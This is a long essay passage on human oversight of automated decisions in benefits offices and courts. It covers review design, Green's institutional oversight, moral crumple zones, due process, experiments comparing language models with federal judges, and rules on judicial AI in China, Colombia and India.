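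Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked 82 test answers. They had twenty minutes, or under fifteen seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything, which they disliked and found inefficient. When asked to design something better, the groups put borderline cases together or started with those in which the AI had least confidence, and two groups removed the accept button for individual answers. Removing the button suits exam marking, where the overseer is looking for faults in a batch, but on a benefits desk it would mean that the AI's decision counted as approved in any case nobody opened.

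### One benefit desk, redesigned

Suppose a benefits office uses software to find people whose savings seem to be over the limit. An official opens a case and sees a red banner reading "87% likely ineligible", a large button to confirm, and a small link to a form for disagreeing. The office expects each official to handle sixty cases a day, which allows about seven minutes per case. The office could use the measures above to redesign this process as follows.

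On this view, making official review real would begin with limiting what the software may do. *AllotNet* (2026), a design for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system queue people for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". Applied to government payments, this rule would mean that payments continue until an official has decided.

When the official opens the case, the screen shows the claim, the bank record, the claimant's messages and the legal test, but no banner or score. As with DWP's advances, the queue also includes some cases the software did not flag. The official records a provisional decision and a sentence of reasons before seeing the software's result. The EDPS suggests this order for work that isn't urgent, and researchers have tested in experiments whether it helps.

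The software's output appears only then. Each statement links to the record it came from, a feature missing from the asylum summaries in the pilot, and the screen lists information the software lacks, such as who owns the money. If the official is still inclined to stop the payments, they then phone the claimant. The final screen has two buttons of the same size and colour, and both prompt the official for brief reasons.

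Some cases then go to a second reviewer. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes" check. In one, the second person reviews the first person's decision, and in the other, both decide without knowing what the other thinks. The second version suits this desk better, because a colleague's decision can sway a reviewer as much as a score can. The office would call a second reviewer when the first switched from paying to stopping after seeing the software's output, when stopping would leave a household unable to pay its rent, and for a random share of the other decisions to stop payment. It wouldn't call one merely because the first reviewer disagreed with the software, since that would make disagreeing slow and conspicuous. The office also needs a rule, set in advance, for cases where the two reviewers differ and both have good reasons, for example that payment continues.

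Finally, one named manager understands the system's limits, answers for its results and can switch it off. The ICO suggests a fallback to manual processing if reviewers find a serious fault, and a way to re-examine past decisions. Without the fallback, a manager who finds a fault in the software has to either let it keep making wrong decisions or stop issuing decisions altogether.

### Whether real review costs too much

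The obvious objection is that the redesigned desk would use up the savings that justified the software. Suppose the office decides 10,000 claims a month and a careful decision takes half an hour. Deciding them all by hand takes 5,000 hours. With software and a two-minute signature on each claim, it takes about 330. Careful review of every case brings the total back to 5,000 hours, and the office has to pay for the software too. Published savings can also leave out time spent checking. The 23 minutes in the Home Office pilot covers only the officials' time, not that of the specialists who checked every summary first.

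Defenders of review reply that the office can concentrate review on risky cases. Suppose software approves 8,500 straightforward claims and sends 1,500 to officials, who spend 750 hours on them. Second reviews of 300 cases add 150 hours, and a random check of 2% of the automatic approvals adds 85. The total is 985 hours, about a fifth of the time needed to handle every claim manually. The real total would be higher because difficult cases take longer than average, but the office would still save much of that time.

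This depends on identifying the risky cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the software decides, and if it has several, a human chooses among them. In some tasks this has made the combined decisions more accurate. But the 95% is an average over cases like those used to calibrate the software, and the rate may be much lower for people in unusual circumstances. The set can also contain a single wrong answer, and then the case never reaches a human. It is safer to choose cases for review partly by how much harm a mistake would do to the claimant, which doesn't depend on how well the software estimates its own uncertainty.

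Random checks cover some of what the software misses, but the EDPS notes that they usually happen after the decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may get no help. Suppose that, in the example, 1% of the automatic approvals set the payment too low, which would affect 85 people a month. The check would find one or two of them on average, and none in nearly one month in five. Over a year it would find about twenty, enough to alert the office to a fault in the software. About a thousand other people would still be underpaid unless the office went back and looked for them.

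## The view that the main check must lie outside the reviewer

In the last example, the office that had underpaid people also decided whether they ever got their money. The same office would set the caseload, buy the software and write the targets. Critics of official review think this leaves too much to one body. Some want an elected or independent body to approve each system before an agency uses it. Others want the person affected to have a strong right to challenge the decision afterwards.

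### What 41 policies ask of the human

Green makes a detailed case for approval before use. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. He surveyed 41 documents, of which 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk assessments in criminal justice and child protection.

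He found three approaches. One, taken by twenty documents, all of them laws or bills, is to restrict solely automated decisions or require safeguards for them. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. More than half of the twenty documents explicitly let people ask for a human to look at the decision afterwards.

Another fourteen stress discretion, meaning that an official may depart from the output. They include all ten documents on the American risk assessments, whose makers and users answer criticism by pointing to that freedom. One of these tools, COMPAS, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. Its developer, Northpointe, accepts that the tool makes mistakes and says staff should override it where appropriate.

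The last seven require "meaningful" human input, because their drafters saw that a token human could satisfy weaker wording. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must have the authority and competence to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

Green first objects that hardly any evidence supports policies requiring human oversight. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an official sign off on them. In most of the studies he cites, officials with real discretion tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Explanations can also make people trust a wrong output more.

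Green also makes an argument that doesn't depend on any single experiment. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. The argument is strong for pure prediction, but weaker where the official has information that the software lacks. For example, an official can find out that the savings in an account belong to a dead parent's estate without being a better forecaster than the model. Green's answer is that people who see a score tend to give more weight to whatever the score emphasises, often without noticing. If an agency knows that its software leaves out something essential, he thinks it should fix the software or stop using it.

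His second objection is that these policies legitimize bad systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory. Courts have no reason to use scores that never change a sentence. But if the scores do change some sentences, the court's doubts about their accuracy still apply, and a judge's discretion does little to address them.

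Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, the loop consists of sensors sending information to a controller, which sends instructions back. A benefits decision has no such return path, so they think the phrase mostly reassures people without telling them what the human does. They advise readers who see the phrase to ask what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has shown that the human has it.

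Green's second objection would hold even if the first were wrong. Reviewers who corrected all of a system's errors would also make it harder to argue that the agency should never have bought it.

### Who takes the blame

Reviewers can be blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing, while the technology's reputation stays intact. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

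One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level and shut off pumps that would have helped. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring computers had to fly manually. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news reports emphasized the pilots' role.

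The operators and pilots did make mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects that the designers and managers are left out of the explanation. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software now controls most of a typical flight. She writes that control is now distributed but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

The same thing can happen in government. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. By then the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The detective should have checked further, but the chief's department had chosen to use a tool with that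 record.

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and she gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Wrong benefit decisions also tend to come to light slowly and in large numbers, so a junior official may be less exposed to blame than the Detroit detective. The risk is greater when one case makes the news, for example when an official overrules a warning and the money goes to a fraudster.

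### Written reasons, evidence and a vote

Green proposes a remedy he calls institutional oversight. The agency first writes a report justifying its use of the algorithm, with evidence that any human oversight will work. The public or a democratically accountable body then reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until they approve.

In its report, the agency has to show that an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, because he thinks they would be unjust even if accurate. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given its test results, how open it is to inspection and what is at stake.

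Comparing savings with a fixed limit needs little discretion, so reliable software could do most of it. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment needs a lot of discretion, and if the model is also unreliable, Green would leave the decision entirely to people. If the decision needs little discretion or the model is reliable, but not both, people would decide by default, and the agency could use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps.

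If humans and software are to work together, the agency must also test the combination. Green suggests starting with quick online experiments on members of the public, then studying practitioners in a laboratory. The agency should go ahead only if decisions improve and the reviewers can do what the policy expects of them. After launch it should keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether officials override the software differently for people of different races. Throughout, the starting assumption is that human oversight doesn't work, and the agency has to prove otherwise. Under this rule DWP would have had to publish evidence about how well officials handle flagged requests before it used its advances model.

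Green's example of the vote is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A department publishes a report on the proposed uses and effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting and then approves or rejects the proposal.

For state and federal agencies he suggests something like "notice and comment", the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. This is a weaker check than the one in Cambridge because the agency still makes the decision, though courts often examine whether it took the comments seriously.

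### Designing for distrust

Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, agrees with Green that the problem is one of institutional design. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can risk trusting a government because elections, courts and limited terms protect them if it fails them. Laux would design AI oversight in the same way, assuming that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. He applies this to the official who influences a decision as it is made and to the auditor or appeal body that corrects it later.

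Laux proposes six principles: justification, limited terms for overseers, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability that people can enforce in court, and transparency. These can conflict. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a motive to please the client, so rotating auditors makes them more independent. But rotation also replaces people who know the system with people who don't, so he would combine it with a minimum standard of competence.

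The European Commission's draft of the AI Act required two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acted on it. A second person makes it harder for one corrupt or careless official to do harm. But Laux points out that two people are almost always too few to gain much accuracy by pooling their judgements, and he would add a third if accuracy were the aim. The "four-eyes" check on the redesigned benefits desk has the same limitation.

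The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of trying to remove that bias from human oversight. Laux's institutional principles depend less on overseers noticing their own bias, because other people can catch their mistakes.

He also points out a problem with Green's demand for evidence. Researchers can measure whether reviewers prevent injuries, but they have no agreed way to measure how well reviewers protect a fundamental right. An agency could report precise figures on fairness without saying which kind of fairness it had measured, even though that choice is contested.

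### A hearing for the person affected

Approval concerns the system as a whole, and a well-tested system can still be wrong about a particular person. The US Constitution generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard when it takes away their liberty or property. General rules affect too many people for individual hearings, so agencies consult the public on them instead. Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time, without the safeguards of either procedure.

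Programmers change a policy when they turn it into code, often by accident, and those changes become new rules. Colorado's benefits software broke state and federal law by applying income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also asked people seeking food stamps whether they were beggars. Nobody had consulted the public on either change.

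A person first needs notice, which should set out the issue, the government's evidence and how the agency decides. Citron found that systems in California and Texas had ended people's benefits without warning. Other agencies sent letters with few reasons, and some couldn't have given more because their software kept no record of how it reached a result. She would require every system to keep an audit trail that logs the facts, who entered them, and the rule the software applied at each step.

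Good reasons must do more than explain a decision clearly. "Your savings are over the limit" is easy to understand, but the claimant also needs to know which account and date the agency means, and whether the result would change if the money belonged to someone else.

At the hearing that follows, the person can present evidence and question witnesses before an impartial decider. Citron doubts that the officials who run these hearings are impartial about the software, since they may treat human witnesses evenly but still presume that the computer is right. American courts remove a decision-maker who has a personal or financial interest in a case, but not one who trusts software too much. Citron would train hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain in detail how far they relied on the system. The training is a weak point in her proposal, since Green cites research in which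 automation bias persisted after people were trained.

A claimant may also need an expert to find the fault in the code. Under the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court deciding how much procedure to require weighs the person's interest, the errors that the extra procedure would prevent and the cost to the government. Citron expects a request for an expert to fail this test, because the fee looks enormous beside one person's benefits. She thinks this calculation is wrong for software, because an expert has to find a fault in the code only once, while ordinary hearings cost money every time.

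Suppose the expert costs $20,000 and has a one in ten chance of finding a fault that costs each affected person $1,500. For one claimant the expected benefit is $150, so a court would refuse. If the fault affects 400 people, the expected benefit is $60,000, three times the cost. The expert is worth paying for if the fault affects at least 134 people. This assumes that the agency then corrects the code for everybody. If it pays the one person who complained and changes nothing else, the expected benefit is still $150, as the court calculated.

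The last element is a remedy. Citron argues that an agency can hold a hearing before it acts, because programming mistakes happen all the time and the agency can predict them. Some lawyers might still say that compensation afterwards is enough, citing *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981). But in that case the Supreme Court held that a prisoner whose parcel went missing through guards' negligence had no right to a hearing beforehand because the state couldn't have predicted the loss. American courts already require a hearing before an agency ends someone's Medicaid. For a person on a low income, having the hearing first may matter more than anything else in the procedure, because a wrongly stopped payment can mean missed rent long before an appeal succeeds.

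In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that recent American proposals concentrate on governing systems in advance and as a whole. They argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process but adapted to AI. Other countries have moved in this direction. Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions, and in 2020 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommended effective means of contesting them.

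### When approval becomes a formality

A council can rubber-stamp a system just as an official can rubber-stamp a case. A councillor who has a long technical report, no independent adviser and a vote that evening is in much the same position as a reviewer who has a score and two minutes to decide. The agency writes the report, so it chooses most of what the councillor sees. In Albania, the agency that led the drafting of the requirements for the new procurement system is under criminal investigation over its tenders.

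Consultation can fail too. In 2008 Citron acknowledged the complaint that notice-and-comment rulemaking had already fallen into disuse because of cost and delay. Green reports that 62 civil society organisations asked the European Commission, before it proposed the AI Act in 2021, to prohibit several uses of AI. The draft banned a few practices but permitted most of the uses the organisations had listed, labelling them "high-risk".

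Green's criticism of human oversight can also be applied to his own proposal. If a token reviewer makes a bad system look safe, a token vote could do so even more effectively, because the agency can say that elected representatives approved it. His best reply is that the vote comes with a published justification. If the system later fails, people can compare the results with what the agency promised, and its leaders can't easily blame a clerk. But this works only if someone goes back to the justification and the agency has to seek approval again when it retrains the model or changes a threshold.

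To make approval harder to fake, Citron proposes that independent policy experts write hypothetical cases with known correct answers, including unusual ones, and that the agency run them through the software before launch and after every policy change. A council that can't read code can still understand a list of cases the software got wrong. According to Citron, contractors launched the systems in Colorado and Texas without adequate testing, and a bidder competing on price has little reason to include it. She also suggests review boards that include affected people, citing a Denver welfare board that had recipients as members. The test cases would catch mistakes like the limits on breast cancer patients, but they wouldn't show whether a reviewer notices when the software is wrong.

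Canada partly meets the requirements of Green's first stage. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete an impact assessment before it starts using a system, and to publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels of impact, with stricter requirements at higher levels. At the top two levels, "high" and "very high", the process must include specific points at which a human can intervene, and a human must make the final decision.

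Publication lets journalists, lawyers and claimants learn that a system exists and challenge what the department wrote about it. But the department answers the questions itself, and a lower score means fewer obligations. The final human decision is also the kind of safeguard that Green distrusts. He surveyed the field and found no policy, including Canada's, that required an agency to test humans and software together before launch or to obtain public approval. The Canadian assessments are therefore evidence that a government can make agencies publish their reasoning, but not that outside approval stops bad systems.

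The American cities that have banned police facial recognition provide better evidence for public control. Green notes that campaigners there had to overcome considerable resistance from the agencies. Benefit recipients are often less well organised, and many voters may be content with a system that is harsh on recipients. A majority vote then offers them little protection, so the individual's right to a hearing becomes more important.

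### When few people appeal

Green's main complaint about appeals is that they place the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many don't know that they can ask for a review or don't have the time and help they need to do so. Those who do ask may wait a long time for their money. In the UK, they may also worry that a review of their Universal Credit claim will reduce their payments.

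Suppose software wrongly cuts payments to 1,000 people. If 100 of them appeal and 60 win, the agency can report that 60% of appeals succeed, even though 940 people still have the wrong decision. The winners are also likely to be people who have an adviser or write confidently, so the agency gets a distorted picture of whom its software harms.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* raises a different objection, that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This is a good reason not to let an official second-guess a probability using the same data. It is a weaker argument against the hearing Citron describes, because the claimant can present facts the software never had. The essay acknowledges that humans, unlike machines, can respond to new arguments and information. An appeal is therefore most useful when the dispute is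 about facts or about what counts as a good reason, and least useful when it is only about the exact probability.

Defenders of appeals can also point to ways of reducing the burden on claimants. If the agency must give full notice and hold a hearing before it stops a payment, people don't have to go without money while they contest the decision. If the software keeps an audit trail, they don't have to reconstruct the decision themselves. Citron adds that one person's case can protect others who never complained, provided it exposes a fault in the code.

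Appeals also reveal when people have been wrongly flagged or refused, errors that agencies have little reason to look for. Citron gives the example of the US "No Fly" list. If a terrorist gets onto a plane, officials will study the software and tighten it, but they probably won't study it if it flags a four-year-old. An agency that corrects its system only when it is too lenient will make it steadily harsher. The same could happen with benefits if officials look for overpayments but not for wrongful refusals.

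An approval body could use this information by approving a system for, say, two years and making renewal depend on what the agency had learned from appeals. The agency would have to show which faults the successful appeals had uncovered, whether it had corrected them, and whether it had found and paid the other 940 people.

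## The case for full automation and the case for keeping decisions human

Green would leave a decision to people or to software depending on how much discretion it needs and how reliable the software is. Other writers go much further in one direction, either letting the machine decide without a human reviewer or keeping the machine out. Both camps dislike the compromise in which a machine decides and a person signs off. Solove and Matsumi (2024), who favor human decisions, think people often do badly at reviewing an algorithm's output, and defenders of automation start from much the same observation.

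### A right to a good machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: that humans are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that the state should treat each person as an individual, and that machine decisions harm third parties. He concludes that none of them supports such a right, and that people should instead have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated" machine decision.

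In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. About 20% of the defendants it gives a 20% chance of missing a court date should miss it. But if 5% of claims are fraudulent, a tool that gives every claimant a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated and still useless for finding the fraudulent ones. Huq wants more than calibration in this sense, since he expects the same right to handle most concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

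According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq also thinks a right to a human decision could block future improvements, and that we should aim for "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". Correcting a software fault helps everyone it affects, whereas retraining one official improves only that official's decisions. Huq concedes that machines may be worse than people at some decisions.

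Under the version of the right defended in the Psyche essay, a claimant could complain mainly about being judged by a poor tool, and less about getting a wrong decision. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a grading tool whose low marks are challenged mainly by wealthy parents. If human reviewers give in to these parents, they replace correct marks with wrong ones and total errors rise. The essay therefore proposes that reviewers examine the tool's overall performance as well as single cases.

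That works well for exam marks but is hard on the woman who was holding her late mother's savings. Even if the software is wrong about only one claimant in a hundred, she could reasonably object that her case is one of the errors.

### Opinions that persuade

Judges do more than predict, so calibration is a poor test of whether software could replace them. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposes judging software by its written opinions. He argues that if it regularly wins opinion-writing competitions against human judges, and is adequately protected against hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge, whether or not anything resembling human judgement produced the text. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said it would be hard to justify preferring judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

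One merit of the test is that someone could run it. But language models are good at being persuasive, and an opinion can persuade because it leaves out the document that mattered. Readers who see only the opinions would not know about the omission. The panel would need the full case file and enough time to read it, which would make the competition much more expensive.

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute and little else, have no consistent reason to resist automated judging. He imagines a new republic in 2030 where elected humans write the laws and a state language model called "Judge.AI" applies them. People could also ask it for an opinion before they act. This is attractive because courts answer such questions slowly, if at all. A claimant could find out whether her mother's money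 counts against her claim before it costs her a month's rent.

### Two experiments with federal judges

The best evidence for full automation comes from giving language models cases that real judges had already decided in experiments. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal adapted from a war crimes trial at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether a conviction required that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Earlier researchers had written four versions of the case, in which the defendant was either remorseful and active in postwar reconciliation or contemptuous of the court, and the precedent in the file supported either upholding or reversing the conviction.

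Thirty-one US federal judges and 91 law students had each decided one version of the case. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The clearest difference came when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in every run, while only about 40% of the judges did. With the same precedent but an unsympathetic defendant, every judge upheld the conviction, and GPT-4o did so in 24 of 25 runs.

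So the judges apparently responded to the man's character, which has no obvious bearing on the legal question, though none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A written opinion doesn't reliably show why a human judge decided as they did. This weakens both the demand for human reasons and Volokh's test, because his panel would judge only the opinion.

The groups of judges were small, averaging fewer than eight per version, and each judge had only an hour. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge who departed from it wasn't necessarily wrong. GPT-4o couldn't process the longest documents in full and worked from its own summaries, which may have left out the sympathetic details. When Posner and Saran repeated the test on newer models, half of those that could read all the documents in full showed some effect of sympathy, in one case in the opposite direction. Still,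 the results of 12 of 14 reruns were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

Posner and Saran think this resemblance to students counts against the machine, since few people believe that students make better judges than professionals. That inference seems too quick, because students could be worse than judges at running a trial or sensing that a witness is lying and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm in a fully briefed appeal.

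The next experiment in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a much more ordinary dispute, a car accident in which the judge only has to choose between the laws of two states. Kansas caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska would let the injured passenger receive the full $750,000. In some versions, the court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, it must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both people lived.

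GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in every run. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. With so few judges, the true rate could be anywhere between about 40% and 65%, but even 65% would be poor. Sympathy doesn't explain the low rate, because this time the judges didn't favour the more likeable party. Some may have used the discretion that a phrase like "most significant relationship" gives them, so a departure from the legally correct answer was not necessarily a mistake.

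Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Like GPT-5, it dates from 2025. Newer models can't improve on a perfect score, so this case is no longer much use for comparing them. GPT-4o and its contemporaries were already outdated when the paper appeared. Only older models without step-by-step reasoning did worse than the judges, and only slightly.

In both experiments, however, the facts were already settled. The war crimes file contained a statement of agreed facts, and in the accident case a previous judge had supposedly made the findings before falling ill. The results are strong evidence that a current model applies a stated rule to stated facts more reliably than a hurried judge, but no evidence that it could establish whose money is in a claimant's account.

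### Being an exception, and being judged by an equal

One argument for human decisions is that each person deserves a judgement on their own circumstances. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers criteria for checking whether they get one. A rule learned from data may be right on average but wrong for a particular person, so whoever applies it should consider how closely it is tailored to the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm a mistake would do.

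Tailoring a prediction to one person can make it less certain, because fewer past cases are similar enough to use. Suppose a model estimates from 10,000 past cases that 20% of claimants with savings over the limit are still entitled to payment. The standard error of that estimate is 0.4 percentage points. If only 25 of those cases involve people holding a dead parent's money, a 20% estimate based on them alone has a standard error of 8 points. An official avoids this problem by asking the claimant for the will, but software could ask for it too, so the right to be an exception doesn't by itself require a human.

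Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for an argument for human decision-makers that would still hold if machines improved. They expect the usual defence, that humans catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin as technology evolves". They propose instead a principle they call role-reversibility, which holds that in a democracy the people who make decisions should be liable to have such decisions made about them. A juror who convicts a neighbour, for example, knows that a neighbour could one day judge the juror. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, because a machine that can't be imprisoned stands outside this arrangement, however accurate it is.

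This explains a common intuition about criminal trials better than accuracy does, but it fits much of government less well. An immigration officer who is a citizen will never need a visa from their own country. A judge with a secure salary could in theory claim Universal Credit, but that possibility probably does little to restrain their decisions. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) raises the deeper objection that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same ends in other ways. If the point is to restrain people who hold power over others, a judge with no interests of its own may need less restraint, although whoever controls the software would need more.

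Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, reply in effect that one of those ends is mercy, which they consider impossible to automate even in principle. A legislature could program software to cut sentences for remorse, but that would be another rule, and mercy is a decision not to insist on the rule. The war crimes experiment shows a problem with trusting judges to show mercy. A man's later regrets may be a good reason to shorten his sentence, but they are a poor reason to find that he never committed the crime. The judges who let him off may have been showing mercy at the wrong stage without admitting it.

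Solove and Matsumi add that automation can change what an assessment measures as well as its result. Software tends to rely on what can be counted, so an assessment of whether someone can cope at home may gradually become a count of their hospital visits. Officials who use forms do this too, but an official who meets the person can at least notice what the form leaves out.

### Three courts that reserve judgment for judges

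The remaining argument is that the authority to imprison citizens or stop their income should belong to a person whom others can question, overrule and, if necessary, remove. Top courts in China, Colombia and India have adopted versions of this principle in rules or rulings, but each version leaves a gap.

China's rule is the most absolute. Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bars AI from deciding in place of a judge however far the technology advances, and responsibility ultimately falls on whoever makes the decision. The rule would therefore stand however well AI scored in an experiment like Posner and Saran's. But besides the warnings about unusual rulings, the same document encourages courts to develop software that generates legal documents, so a judge may sign a draft written by a machine.

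In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's constitutional court considered whether a judge who used ChatGPT had still decided the case himself. A mother had sued a health insurer over fees and transport costs for her autistic son. The appeal judge ruled for the boy in January 2023 and included ChatGPT's answers to his questions in the judgment. The court let the ruling stand as the work of a judge because he had chosen the legal basis and resolved the case before using the software, but it criticised him for falling short on transparency and responsibility.

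Under the ruling, Colombian judges may use AI for administration and for correcting or summarising text. They may not use it to interpret facts or evidence, give reasons for a decision or make the decision. They must disclose what they used it for and check what it produced. Unlike the Chinese court, the Colombian court called its guidance a first approach, to be reassessed as technology and regulation change.

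Deciding before consulting the software is a sensible rule, and the redesigned benefits desk uses the same order, but it is hard to prove that a judge followed it. The court relied on the order of the steps in the written judgment, and a judge who asked ChatGPT first could easily describe the steps in the approved order. A later criminal case came to light only because of a mistake. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that defence lawyers found a signed draft in the digital file, sentencing their client to 18 years, before the trial had finished. Parts of the draft's analysis of the evidence showed signs of AI. The trial court said it had uploaded the draft by mistake and that the draft wasn't final. Colombia's Supreme Court moved the case to another judge.

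India's rules are the most detailed, but they are only a draft. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) were open for comment until 15 July, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft in late November. The rules would ban courts from scoring a person's risk of fleeing or reoffending, or a witness's credibility, and no authority could relax the ban. They are much stricter than the Wisconsin ruling in *Loomis*, which allowed risk scores at sentencing.

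The draft forbids a court to reach an outcome by algorithm alone, and it forbids AI to adjudicate or sentence "without mandatory Human-in-the-Loop". The AI's output must be advisory, and the judge must evaluate it independently. These rules on adjudication are looser than they first appear, because they would seem to allow a machine to propose a sentence and a judge to approve it. Both camps in this debate distrust that arrangement.

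The draft also makes the individual officer solely accountable for a decision made with AI. A judge couldn't use the system's opacity or an invented precedent as an excuse. Yet every court must look for ways to use AI and record its reasons for refusing a tool. A judge could therefore come under pressure to use software that a committee chose and then take all the blame for its mistakes, which is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Naming a responsible human satisfies the argument from authority only if that human has real control.

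### No agreed answer, and no time

The argument for automation is strongest when everybody can recognise a correct decision. Researchers can check later whether a defendant came to court, which is why bail is a popular subject for studies of prediction. They can't check in the same way whether a claimant had a good enough reason to miss an appointment, or whether a sentence was fair. An agency can still produce an accuracy figure for such decisions, but it usually measures agreement with officials, as DWP's figures for its advances model do. A model could score well by copying the officials' prejudices.

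Posner and Saran doubt that there is an objective standard for saying whether GPT-4o or the judges did better in the war crimes case. More experiments won't settle the question, because people who think judges should follow the law whatever the consequences will prefer GPT-4o, while those who think the law stays tolerable because judges bend it will prefer the judges.

The coin-toss result is also a problem for defenders of human judgement. Disagreement between judges is easier to defend when it reflects different views of justice than when they differ, apparently at random, on which state's law governs a car accident with $500,000 at stake. A party who loses because of a judge's mistake gains nothing from the fact that a fellow human made it.

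Those who want to keep decisions human also have to account for delays. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) describes Indian judges trying out AI tools in a system with tens of millions of pending cases. A promise of human judgement may be worth very little to someone waiting years for compensation.

Suppose 1,000 people have valid claims. A human tribunal takes 40 weeks and wrongly refuses 50 of them. Software answers the same day but wrongly refuses 100, who can then appeal to the tribunal. The other 900 get their money 40 weeks sooner. If all 100 appeal and the tribunal makes mistakes at its usual rate, only five end up with nothing. If ten appeal, about 90 end up with nothing. At least 53 must appeal for the software to leave fewer people wrongly refused than the tribunal would alone. This assumes that the tribunal judges each appeal afresh and isn't swayed by the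 software's refusal.

Courts can use software to reduce delay without letting it decide anything, and India's draft allows it to help schedule hearings. Even scheduling isn't neutral, because a prisoner whose bail hearing is listed for next month in practice loses a month of liberty, whoever eventually decides. The Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the digital court* also raises the question of how this use of software fits with the Chief Justice's power to assign cases to judges.

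### Where they could agree

Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, with human judges able to review the result. Huq's followers could accept this because the machine really decides, and most defenders of human judgement could accept it because people can still get a human decision by asking. Estonia's procedure for undisputed debts already works roughly this way. Automatic approvals are even easier to accept, since few people need another person to consider their case before they receive an advance.

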